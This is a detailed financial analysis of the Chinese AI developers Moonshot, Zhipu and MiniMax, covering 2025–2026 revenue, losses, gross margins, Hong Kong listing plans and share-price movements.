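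DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable multiple for it. Its valuation rose from just over $50 billion in June to about $74 billion in September. At Moonshot's multiple, the September figure would require about $1.5 billion of annualized revenue. The terms of the June round also make the valuation a weak guide to what DeepSeek is worth. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reports that commercial investors such as Tencent accepted non-voting shares that they can't sell for five years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in almost $3 billion of the $7.4 billion raised.

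Moonshot's valuation therefore looks moderate compared with those of its Chinese rivals and high compared with those of the American companies. The comparison with Chinese rivals depends heavily on Zhipu's share price, which fell by about a sixth over the summer.

### How much revenue would justify $50 billion

Revenue multiples only compare one price with another. A more direct test is to ask how much Moonshot would have to earn, once it is a mature and profitable company, to be worth $50 billion. That depends on its profit margin (the share of revenue left after all costs) and its price-to-earnings ratio, which is the company's value divided by its yearly profit:

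**Revenue needed = valuation ÷ (profit margin × price-to-earnings ratio)**

A successful software company might reasonably keep 20% of its revenue as profit and be valued at 25 times that profit. If Moonshot eventually did the same, it would need $2 billion in annual profit, and therefore $10 billion in annual revenue, to be worth $50 billion. That revenue is ten times its August rate and five times its target for the end of 2026.

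| Profit margin | At 15 times profit | At 25 times profit | At 40 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33.3 billion | $20 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 20% | $16.7 billion | $10 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 30% | $11.1 billion | $6.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 40% | $8.3 billion | $5 billion | $3.1 billion |

The profit margin matters as much as the ratio of valuation to profit, and it depends on how Moonshot sells its models. Moonshot may never reach a 20% margin if it mainly sells tokens from its own chips, in competition with other hosts of the same model. It could do better by mainly collecting a share of other companies' sales, which involves few direct costs. At a 40% margin and a valuation of 25 times profit, Moonshot would need $5 billion in annual revenue to justify $50 billion. If all of that revenue came from a 30% share of sales, cloud companies would have to sell almost $17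 billion worth of Kimi models a year.

The table also understates the revenue Moonshot needs, because it gives the revenue at which the company is worth what investors have already paid, and they want a gain. An investor who expects 15% a year for five years needs Moonshot to be worth about $100 billion in 2031, which would take $20 billion of revenue at a 20% margin and 25 times profit. Starting from $2 billion at the end of 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 58% a year for five years. It will need to grow faster if Moonshot has to sell new shares to cover its losses, because the investor will then own a smaller part of the company.

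Moonshot would have to grow 58% a year for five years and be turning a fifth of its revenue into profit by the end. It is growing much faster than that in 2026, but few companies have kept up 58% growth for five years.

### The route to a Hong Kong listing

Moonshot was already preparing to go public months before K3. By late March it had begun talks with the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs. The main obstacle to a listing was its legal structure.

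Like Alibaba and Tencent, Moonshot had a holding company in the Cayman Islands, in which its investors owned shares. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so such a holding company typically controls the business in China through contracts instead of owning it. Lawyers call the Chinese business a variable interest entity (VIE), and Hong Kong investors call companies with offshore parents "red chips". MiniMax listed with this structure in January (Caixin Global, 2026).

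China's securities regulator then signalled that companies based abroad could find it harder to get approval. The Decoder attributed this partly to Meta's attempt to buy the AI start-up Manus, which Beijing blocked. Moonshot asked for an exemption, but by May its chances looked slim, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). That month, Moonshot emailed shareholders that it would begin dismantling its offshore structure, Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported.

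On 29 July, the Chinese operating company became a joint-stock company, the form it needs to list. In early August, a person close to the fundraising denied that Moonshot would apply to the exchange that month, TechNode reported. The denial proved correct, though only by a few days. The Chinese publication LatePost broke the news of the confidential application on 2 September, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, and Reuters confirmed it with three sources of its own.

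The amount Moonshot wants to raise is less certain. A Reuters story carried by DealStreetAsia, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, gives $3 billion and names Deutsche Bank as a third adviser. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that Moonshot was considering $5 billion. Constantin also noted that US export controls restrict the chips China can buy but not the capital its companies can raise. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, new shareholders would own 5.7% of Moonshot if it raised $3 billion, or 9.1% if it raised $5 billion.

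Ruberry attributes Moonshot's interest in a second listing in Shanghai to its need for cash and to the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion in July and was completing another round in September, so it was unlikely to be short of money unless it planned to spend a great deal, probably on chips.

In July Moonshot told investors it could list within six months. By September, the financial publication IFR expected the listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*. By October, reports mentioned only the first quarter of 2027. Kitson added that Chinese agencies had reportedly opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could change the date and the amount.

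On 13 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was deactivating its Cayman company and moving investors' stakes to the main Chinese company, according to Sacra's summary. Moonshot had planned to finish this by the end of July. Reuters' sources had said that Moonshot needed to unwind the structure before it applied to list, so it may have moved the business in time and left the transfer of some shareholdings until later. The Journal gave no date for the listing.

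### What a prospectus would reveal

The Hong Kong exchange keeps a confidential application private until its listing committee has heard it. The company then has to publish a near-final prospectus with audited accounts. These accounts can't be more than six months old when the final prospectus appears, so a prospectus dated March 2027 would have to cover Moonshot's business until at least September 2026, including the first two and a half months of K3 sales.

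The accounts would show Moonshot's recognized revenue, instead of an annualized figure, and its gross margin. If the margin on API sales is 40% or more, Moonshot can pay for a good deal of research from its own sales. If the margin is close to zero, growth in API revenue adds little to the company's value. Buyers will also want to know how many customers stay and how much Moonshot spends on computing.

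Prospectuses usually break down revenue by product and disclose how much of it comes from the five largest customers. A Moonshot prospectus could therefore show investors how much the company earns from Amazon and other hosts, and how much revenue it would lose if one of them stopped selling Kimi. It would also show what Moonshot pays Alibaba and Tencent, if it rents computers from them, since companies have to report dealings with large shareholders. The prospectus would have to describe the data security investigations if they are important to the business.

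Such documents can cover several years. HKEX, the exchange's operator, published one for a Cayman-registered model developer, evidently MiniMax. It describes the company's operations from January 2022 and the research spending of a team of just over ten people. Moonshot's document could settle how much it earned in 2025.

The first figure reported from Moonshot's accounts may be an enormous net loss. If investors held half of the company in preferred shares that it must count as debt, the rise in its valuation from $4.3 billion to $50 billion would add more than $20 billion to its reported losses. Moonshot's operating cash flow, the money its business takes in or uses up, would be a far better guide to how long the $6.7 billion will last.

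### Arguments for and against the price

Moonshot's investors can cite revenue that grew tenfold between March and August and a listing that may soon let them sell. KrASIA reports that a main aim of investors in the last round was to get shares before the listing. They would profit if public investors in 2027 valued Moonshot at more than $50 billion, even if it didn't earn $10 billion a year. Zhipu's and MiniMax's first months of trading gave them reason to hope for such a valuation.

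KrASIA also takes K3's higher token price and sold-out subscriptions as a sign that Moonshot can raise prices. But the steep price increase was for API tokens, and subscriptions sold out because Moonshot lacked computing capacity. Subscriptions can sell out that way at almost any price. Moonshot can charge more when it has the best open-weight model, but K3 was the best for only a few months.

Sacra identifies risks that could hurt the listing. Anthropic accused Moonshot in September of training on answers from Anthropic's models without permission, and The Information reported in October that answers from OpenAI's Astra had helped Moonshot develop K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly addressed either allegation when Sacra wrote. Even if neither leads to sanctions, large companies may hesitate to build products on a model whose origin is disputed.

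The timing of the listing may also hurt Moonshot's valuation. Zhipu's early shareholders agreed not to sell during a post-listing lock-up that ends in January 2027, just before Moonshot hopes to start trading. If many of them then sell, Zhipu's share price, which made $50 billion look moderate, could fall. KrASIA adds that Hong Kong investors may pay lower multiples as more AI companies list.

Private investors valued Anthropic at 27 times revenue in February. If public investors value Moonshot at the same multiple and it meets its $2 billion revenue target, it will be worth $54 billion, slightly more than its valuation in the last round. If its revenue has stayed at the August level, it will be worth $27 billion at that multiple.

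## Zhipu: audited losses at the maker of the GLM models

Zhipu (Z.ai) is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and publishes the weights of its main models, the GLM series. It has had to publish accounts since listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, whereas Moonshot does not yet publish any. In 2025 Zhipu spent more than four times its revenue on research and development.

### The 2025 loss, line by line

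Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan ($108 million), according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it issued under its legal name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its net loss was 4.72 billion yuan ($702 million), or 6.5 times its revenue. Its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan ($474 million), or 4.4 times its revenue. Press reports give about the same revenue, $107 million, and their figure of almost $500 million for the loss is the adjusted loss. The yuan amounts are converted at 6.72 to the dollar, the rate Zhipu used in its next results.

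| 2025 | Million yuan | Million dollars | For every 100 yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 | 108 | 100 |
| Cost of sales | 428 | 64 | 59 |
| Research and development | 3,180 | 473 | 439 |
| Selling and marketing | 391 | 58 | 54 |
| Administration | 505 | 75 | 70 |
| Revaluation of investors' shares | 937 | 139 | 129 |
| Everything else, net | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net loss** | **4,718** | **702** | **651** |

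The adjusted loss excludes the revaluation, 558 million yuan of share-based pay, and 41 million yuan of listing costs. The revaluation cost Zhipu no cash, and it ended in January, when the listing converted the early investors' shares into ordinary shares. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because employees who didn't receive shares would probably want more cash.

Research spending accounts for 84% of Zhipu's operating loss of 3.79 billion yuan. Without that spending, Zhipu would still have had an operating loss of 606 million yuan, because its gross profit of 297 million covered only a third of its selling and administrative costs.

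Zhipu had revenue of 125 million yuan and a net loss of 788 million in 2023, according to *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (孙, 2026). Both had grown about sixfold by 2025.

### How much of the research bill is computing

Zhipu doesn't report how much of its research spending goes on computing, but at least 1.82 billion yuan of its 2025 research spending, or 57%, went on things other than staff. This minimum assumes that all 1.36 billion yuan of the company's employee pay, including shares, went to researchers. The real proportion must be higher, since Zhipu also pays salespeople and administrators.

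Most of that money probably went to the companies that rent computers to Zhipu. Knowledge Atlas Technology lists staff costs and these companies' fees as the two main reasons research spending rose in 2025. At the end of the year, Zhipu owed its computing suppliers 727 million yuan, partly for inference. That was slightly more than its revenue for the year.

The share of research spending that goes to staff has since fallen. In the first half of 2026 Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research, while its entire payroll was 482 million yuan, so at least 77% of research spending went to things other than pay. These figures come from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which KPMG reviewed but did not audit.

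The same results suggest that Zhipu's spending on computing, for training and inference together, roughly doubled from a year earlier. API revenue grew 28-fold, and Zhipu reports that each yuan spent on computing brought in about 14 times as much API revenue as a year earlier.

### Two businesses with different margins

Until 2026 Zhipu made most of its money by installing GLM on the computers of Chinese companies and public institutions. In March, Mo and Chen still described this on-premise deployment as Zhipu's core business in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. The company also sells API access and the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, and reports the two together as its cloud business.

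Some reports give a gross margin of about 59% for on-premise work. That figure is for the first half of 2025, and the margin has fallen substantially since. The second-half figures in the table come from subtracting the first half from the full year.

| Period | On-premise revenue (million yuan) | On-premise margin | Cloud revenue (million yuan) | Cloud margin | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
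| 2024 | 264 | 66.0% | 48 | 3.3% | 56.3% |
| First half of 2025 | 162 | 59.1% | 29 | −0.4% | 50.0% |
| Second half of 2025 | 372 | 44.4% | 161 | 22.4% | 37.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 129 | 37.9% | 825 | 24.6% | 26.4% |

On-premise work has the higher margin because the customer provides the chips and electricity, so Zhipu's main direct cost is the time of the engineers who install the model.

Zhipu's on-premise margin fell as the work became more customized. The company used to sell mainly general-purpose models, which had a 42.3% margin in the first half of 2026. A growing share of its on-premise revenue now comes from agents built for a particular company's tasks, which take more development and had a 35.6% margin. Maintenance costs also stayed about the same while sales of general-purpose models fell by more than half. Zhipu says it chose to cut back this business and that some customers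 moved to the API. Open weights may also have contributed, since a company with good engineers can install GLM itself, but Zhipu doesn't give this as a reason.

The overall margin nearly halved in a year even though the cloud business became much more profitable. If both businesses had kept their margins from the first half of 2025, the switch to cloud sales would have cut the overall margin to about 8%.

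The cloud margin rose by only about two percentage points between the two half-years and is still surprisingly low given the price and cost changes Zhipu reports. By the end of March, Zhipu had raised API prices by 83% since December. At constant costs per token, that increase would have lifted the margin from 22% to about 58%. Zhipu also reports that its inference cost per token fell by 80% from the beginning of the year, partly because of a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

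Several things could explain the gap. Zhipu may have achieved most of the cost reduction late in the half-year, or only on some of its machines. Its newer models may need more computing per token. The API price increase also doesn't apply to Coding Plan subscribers, who pay a fixed fee and can use a lot of tokens, though Zhipu raised that fee by 30% in February. The accounts for the second half of 2026 should show whether the lower costs were real, because they would have applied for the whole period.

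### Losses as revenue grew fivefold

Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. Its net loss fell to 2 billion yuan from 2.4 billion, according to Mo and Baptista in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

The operating loss grew, but the net loss narrowed because the loss from revaluing investors' shares fell from 429 million yuan to 22 million after the listing.

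| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 | +400% |
| Gross profit | 95 | 252 | +164% |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 | +34% |
| Operating loss | 1,899 | 2,147 | +13% |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752 | 1,964 | +12% |
| Net loss | 2,358 | 2,072 | −12% |

Even the adjusted loss understates what Zhipu loses on its own business, because it is reduced by 144 million yuan of profits from companies in which Zhipu owns a stake. Those profits were ten times as much as the year before and have little to do with selling GLM.

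Zhipu's adjusted loss shrank relative to revenue, from 9.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 2.1 yuan in the first half of 2026. In the later period, its gross profit and other income fell only 15 million yuan short of covering its selling, administrative and similar operating costs, so almost the entire operating loss now came from research spending.

Zhipu spent 2.41 billion yuan on research, selling and administration in the half-year. At a gross margin of 26.4%, it would need revenue of about 9.1 billion yuan every six months to cover those costs, almost ten times its actual revenue.

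Media reports cited by 孙 put Zhipu's annualized revenue at $1 billion in July. If that is right, its monthly revenue was about 560 million yuan, more than half of its total for the first six months of the year. At that rate, it would still have an operating loss of about 1.5 billion yuan every six months if its gross margin and spending stayed the same. To break even with that revenue and spending, it would need a gross margin of about 72%.

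### What GLM-5.2 brought in

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 13 June 2026. 孙 reports that it matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several important tests. The first-half accounts include only 18 days of its sales, so evidence of its commercial success has to come from later reports by Zhipu and the press.

The number of companies and developers registered on Zhipu's platform rose from 5.8 million at the end of June to more than 7.4 million at the end of August, or by about 800,000 a month, compared with fewer than 500,000 in the first half. A headline listed in 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026) puts the total at more than 10 million by 17 November. Many of these users may pay nothing. The number of paying customers who use the platform on a given day rose about sevenfold from the start of the year to the end of August, but Zhipu hasn't said how many there were.

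GLM-5.2 probably had little to do with Zhipu's price increases. API prices were already 83% higher in March, well before GLM-5.2 was released. At the time, agents such as OpenClaw had created more demand than Zhipu had computers to serve. By the end of August, the average selling price had risen 101% since the start of the year. If the two figures measure the same thing, prices rose only about 10% after March.

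In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, which according to the interim results slightly outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. GLM-5.2 had been out for less than three months.

Zhipu says it publishes its weights because a model has to be widely used before the company can learn how it performs on real tasks. Wide use also attracts paying customers. Zhipu reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated GLM-5, an earlier model, within 24 hours of its release. The company did not disclose whether any of them pays for it.

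Zhipu has begun to collect money from companies that host its models. Amazon's Bedrock service had added GLM-5.3 by early October and shares revenue with Zhipu based on usage, according to another headline in 第一财经. Moonshot's similar agreement with Amazon became public two weeks earlier. Neither Zhipu's percentage share nor its revenue from the deal is public, and the deal came too late for the first-half accounts.

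### The share price

Zhipu sold shares at HK$116.20 each when it listed. The price peaked in June at almost 26 times that amount, and by late November it had fallen nearly 90% from its peak.

| Date in 2026 | Price in Hong Kong dollars | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 116.20 (offer price) | Listing |
| 29 May | 1,993 (high during the day) | Months of rising prices for Chinese AI shares |
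| 11 June | 1,048 | Plan for a second listing in Shanghai |
| 22 June | 2,980 (high during the day) | Release of GLM-5.2 |
| 7 July | 1,610 | End of the first ban on share sales by early investors |
| 16 July | 1,548 | Sale of new shares at HK$1,588 |
| 17 July | 1,107 | Launch of Kimi K3 and a fall in technology shares |
| 20 July | 890.50 | Further falls |
| 24 November | 319 | Release of GLM-5.4 |

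Zhipu's shares nearly halved before the release of GLM-5.2. A DoNews column attributed the fall to a share price that was very high relative to revenue, fears that early investors would soon sell, the prospect of higher US interest rates, and a planned second listing that would dilute existing shareholders. Zhipu had announced the listing plan on 1 June in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026). The shares rose 32% on the first trading day after the GLM-5.2 release.

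In July, Zhipu's shares fell 45% in nine trading days, from HK$1,610 on the 7th to HK$890.50 on the 20th. From their June peak, they fell 70% in four weeks. The largest one-day drop, 28%, came on 17 July, just after Moonshot launched K3. Shares in AI computing, semiconductors and memory chips also fell sharply that day, so the launch may not explain the drop. Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, had described losses across the chip industry four days earlier.

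Analysts quoted in *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口* (可, 2026) attributed the fall in Zhipu's share price to several causes, including K3, the wider slump and a price that had risen too fast. One of them added that the rise had been exaggerated because few Zhipu shares were available to trade at first. About 26 million more became available in early July. On 11 July the founder, Tang Jie, wrote to staff that Zhipu would not make short-term commercial returns its priority.

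The share price recovered somewhat over the summer. China Money Network's early September estimate that the company was worth $66 billion implies roughly HK$1,100 a share. The share price then fell about 70% in less than three months. 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026) reported a price of HK$323.60 on 20 November, and the shares closed at HK$319 four days later. They were up just over 2% on 4 December, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026).

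At HK$319 a share, Zhipu is worth about $20 billion, based on the share count in Z.AI's monthly filing, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). That is two-fifths of Moonshot's latest valuation and about 20 times Zhipu's reported July revenue rate.

张 (2026), in *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？*, attributes the later fall in the share price to three things. Investors can now choose among more AI companies, revenue growth hasn't reduced Zhipu's losses, and holders of nearly 40% of its shares will be free to sell from 8 January 2027. In November Zhipu announced that it would buy back up to HK$4 billion of its shares, but the price kept falling.

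张 expects a lasting recovery only when the gross margin stops falling and losses grow more slowly than revenue. Zhipu met the second condition in the first half of 2026, when its revenue grew 400% and its adjusted loss grew 12%. Its new model, GLM-5.4, may make the first condition harder to meet. It reuses an existing model and runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. This saves the cost of training a larger model from scratch but adds computing to every answer, so some of Zhipu's spending moves from research to cost of sales.

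In July Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (27.2 billion yuan) by issuing new shares equal to about 4% of the company, although the share price had already fallen by almost half from its June peak. The sale raised more than six times as much as Zhipu's listing and would cover almost seven years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate. Within a week, the shares had fallen 30% below the price the buyers paid.

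Zhipu also has 20.1 billion yuan of bonds due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, but have no reason to while the shares trade at about a third of that price. Unless the share price recovers or Zhipu finds new lenders, it will have to repay the bonds with cash equal to almost three-quarters of what it raised in July.

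## MiniMax: consumer apps beside open-weight models

Shanghai-based MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu. It also publishes the weights of some of its models, but before the listing it earned about 71% of its revenue from consumer apps, mainly for chatting with fictional characters and making videos. Reported figures for its 2025 losses range from about $250 million to $1.9 billion, and most of the difference comes from an accounting entry.

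### The apps and the API

Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in December 2021. Its first app, Glow, let people chat with AI characters and had five million users within four months. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that MiniMax, under pressure from regulators, repackaged Glow as Talkie for foreign markets. The Chinese version is called Xingye.

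The pre-listing document published by HKEX breaks down revenue for the first nine months of 2025 by product.

| Product | What it does | Average monthly users | Paying users | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | Chats with AI characters | 20.1 million | 1.39 million | $18.8 million | 35% |
| Hailuo AI | Makes videos and images | 5.6 million | 311,000 | $17.5 million | 33% |
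| MiniMax Audio | Turns text into speech | 494,000 | 60,000 | $1.1 million | 2% |
| MiniMax | Agent for research, coding and documents | 1.4 million | 10,000 | $0.8 million | 1% |
| Open Platform | API and services for businesses | 16,000 | 2,500 | $15.4 million | 29% |

Talkie and Xingye have by far the most users, but they earn little from each one. About 60% of their revenue came from advertising, and the average paying user spent $5 in nine months. Hailuo's paying users spent $56 each, mostly on subscriptions.

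The Open Platform sells access to MiniMax's text, video and speech models and charges mainly by use. Its 2,500 paying customers spent about $6,200 each and together brought in nearly as much revenue as Hailuo's 311,000 paying customers. MiniMax also licenses models to companies that want to run them on their own systems.

The apps are available in more than 200 countries and regions, and 73% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China. China Innovation Watch names the United States and Singapore as the largest foreign markets. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over Hailuo videos that showed their characters. The studios could claim up to $75 million, almost as much as the company's revenue for the year. MiniMax denies the claims.

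### How a $512 million loss became $250 million

MiniMax had a net loss of $1,872 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months was $512 million. Some reports give a full-year loss of $250 million, which is an adjusted loss.

The table starts with MiniMax's net loss and removes the three items that the company excludes from its adjusted figure. The 2026 figures and the comparison with early 2025 come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which Ernst & Young reviewed but did not audit.

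| Million dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Less revaluation of investors' shares and convertible bonds | 214.2 | 1,589.9 | 253.9 | 31.0 |
| Less share-based pay | 6.8 | 24.0 | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Less listing costs | – | 6.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| **Adjusted loss** | **244.2** | **250.9** | **138.7** | **293.0** |
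| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $8.00 | $3.17 | $4.56 | $2.51 |

Excluding the revaluation, MiniMax lost $281.8 million in 2025 from running its business, after counting income from its investments. Excluding share-based pay reduces the loss to $257.7 million, and also excluding listing costs reduces it to $250.9 million.

The revaluation is so large because MiniMax's early investors held preferred shares that count as debt, and this debt grows with the company's valuation. At the end of December, MiniMax recorded the debt at $3.6 billion, more than three times its total assets.

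Most of the increase came just before the listing. MiniMax's net loss for the last three months of 2025 was about $1.36 billion, on revenue of less than $26 million. The listing then turned the preferred shares into ordinary ones, as at Zhipu, which eliminated the debt. The revaluation loss in the first half of 2026 was only $31 million, so MiniMax had probably valued the preferred shares at close to the offer price in its year-end accounts.

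The $10 burned for every dollar of revenue in China Innovation Watch's headline is the nine-month net loss divided by revenue, so it includes revaluation, which used no cash. The adjusted loss slightly understates what the company lost on its business with customers, because it includes $40 million of other income in 2025, mainly investment and currency gains.

Whether MiniMax's loss grew or shrank in the first half of 2026 also depends on the measure used. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue in First Half* (2026) reported that its net loss fell 11%. Its adjusted loss more than doubled, while Zhipu's adjusted loss grew only 12% in the same period.

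Research caused most of the increase. MiniMax spent $297 million on it in six months, more than in all of 2025, and attributes the rise mainly to renting computers for training. Its 568 employees cost $69 million, so even if all of them were researchers, at least 77% of the research budget went to expenses other than staff.

### Which business makes money

In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps had a gross margin of 4.7% and its Open Platform had a gross margin of 69.4%. *解禁首日大跌，MiniMax从4100亿跌回现实* (胡, 2026) lists these margins with full-year revenue shares, but they fit the nine-month accounts better, because weighting them by nine-month revenue gives an overall margin of 23.4%, almost exactly the 23.3% that MiniMax reported.

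After direct costs, MiniMax kept less than $5 of every $100 that users and advertisers spent on its apps. People who chat for hours or generate videos use computing power even if they never pay, while businesses on the Open Platform pay for most of what they use.

Revenue has since shifted quickly towards the more profitable business. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

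| Period | App revenue | Open Platform revenue | Overall gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $21.2 million | $9.2 million | 12.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | $31.9 million | $16.8 million | 33.7% |
| First half of 2026 | $42.6 million | $73.9 million | 17.9% |

Open Platform revenue grew eightfold in a year and reached 63% of the total, while app revenue doubled. If both businesses had kept their 2025 margins, this shift would have raised the overall margin to about 46%, but the actual margin was 17.9%. MiniMax attributes the increase from 12.1% a year earlier to more efficient infrastructure, but the margin had almost halved since the second half of 2025.

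The interim results don't give separate margins for the apps and the Open Platform. If the apps still had a margin of 4.7%, the Open Platform's was about 25%. The Open Platform could have kept its 69.4% margin only if the apps cost $73 million to run on revenue of $43 million. That is unlikely, so the API business almost certainly became much less profitable. 胡 reports that M2.7, one of MiniMax's language models, eventually reached a margin of more than 40% on inference, which would also be well below 69.4%.

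Subscriptions for programmers may explain part of the fall. Token use under MiniMax's Coding Plan grew more than tenfold between December and February. On 1 June, when MiniMax released its M3 model, it began charging for some coding plans by the token instead of by the number of requests. One developer calculated that the price of heavy use would rise from 49 yuan to 175. The change should improve the margin if customers stay, but it came too late to affect the first half much.

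MiniMax's annualized revenue is harder to reconcile with its accounts. 胡 cites a Bank of America report that it reached $400 million in April, or $33 million a month. But the company's revenue for the half-year was $116.6 million. If revenue from January to March was at least as high as in the previous quarter, the average for April to June was no more than about $30 million a month. The April figure may be based on a few unusually good weeks, or include customers' advance payments. 第一财经's *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs report that by July management was confident of reaching $1 billion by the end of the year.

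### How much of the revenue comes from open models

MiniMax doesn't report how much it earns from open-weight models. Its Open Platform brought in 63% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which is a rough upper limit on their share. The true share is probably lower, because the platform also sells video, speech and music models and custom work. The limit assumes that M2-her, the model behind Talkie and Xingye, is not open-weight, and it leaves out the small amount earned by the MiniMax agent app.

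MiniMax released M1 in June 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence and M2 that October under the MIT License. Both licences let other companies host the model and sell access without paying its developer. M2 was the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, but MiniMax earned nothing directly from requests that OpenRouter sent to other hosts.

The apps' low margin has little to do with MiniMax's release of open-weight models. Someone who downloads M2 gets neither Talkie's characters nor its audience, and advertisers pay to reach people who use the app. At a 4.7% margin, the apps would have contributed about $2.5 million in 2025 towards selling expenses of $52 million, much of which went on promoting them. They were losing money even before research costs, and would have lost money if MiniMax had kept every model private.

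The company's total loss therefore doesn't measure what openness costs it. MiniMax reports one research figure for text, video, speech and music, so outsiders can't separate the cost of training the open models from the rest. MiniMax also lost more relative to its revenue before it published the weights of any of its main models. Its adjusted loss was $8 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and just over $3 in 2025. Much of that improvement came from rapid growth from very low revenue, so it doesn't show that publishing the weights helped.

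Other companies can host MiniMax's open-weight models and undercut its prices, so any financial cost of openness would be most likely to appear in its API margin. That margin fell in 2026, but so many other things changed that the accounts can't show whether competing hosts contributed.

The division between closed apps and open models has since become less clear. In the summer MiniMax published the weights of H3, a video model. People had downloaded it more than 200 million times by early December, according to *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026). Companies can now offer video generation by running H3 themselves instead of paying MiniMax.

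### The share price

MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 each, and they more than doubled on the first day. As with Zhipu, few shares were available to trade at first (about 5% of the total), which exaggerated the rise. The prices for 8 July and 4 December are calculated from the next trading day's price and percentage change.

| Date in 2026 | Price in Hong Kong dollars | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
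| 9 January | 345 | End of first day, after an offer price of 165 |
| 18 March | 1,330 | All-time high, during the day |
| 8 July | About 363 | Last day before early investors could sell |
| 9 July | 297.40 | Ban on their sales ends |
| 13 July | 222.60 | New share sale and bond issue announced on 10 July |
| 17 July | 216 | Wider fall in technology shares |
| 27 August | 314 | Midday after the interim results |
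| 25 November | 87.40 | Lowest close since listing |
| 4 December | About 156 | Day after the launch of M4 |

MiniMax's shares fell more than 15% on 1 June, when developers complained about M3's pricing. On 9 July, investors who held almost half of the company became free to sell, and the price fell 18% that day. However, 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026) notes that more than 80% of the pre-listing and cornerstone investors had said they would keep their shares.

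The next day MiniMax announced that it would sell 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 and issue HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) reports that MiniMax had already used 77% of the money from its listing that was set aside for infrastructure and model research. The article also attributes the fall in its shares to a lack of buyers, since mainland Chinese investors could not yet trade MiniMax through the link between the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. They could already buy shares in Zhipu, which had risen 13% when its own ban on share sales ended.

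MiniMax's share price fell 40% in the seven trading days to 17 July, and more than 50% over the month to late July. It recovered in August, then fell to little more than half the offer price in November. 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* lists larger losses, stronger competition and pressure on computing supplies among the causes.

The launch of M4 on 3 December brought buyers back to MiniMax's shares. They rose as much as 48% the next day, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), but then lost much of the gain. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, almost as many as Kimi K3, but uses 66 billion of them per token, compared with 104 billion for K3. MiniMax charges foreign customers $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. The output price is less than a third of K3.1 Pro's.

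That price could still be profitable. In tests by SemiAnalysis, one Huawei Ascend 950DT chip running M4 produced 1,589 tokens a second, or 5.7 million an hour, which would sell for almost $18. That figure is for a chip that is always busy, and it leaves out the cost of processing input. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights within weeks, once safety tests are complete. Whether large hosts have to pay MiniMax, as they must pay Moonshot for K3, will depend on the licence.

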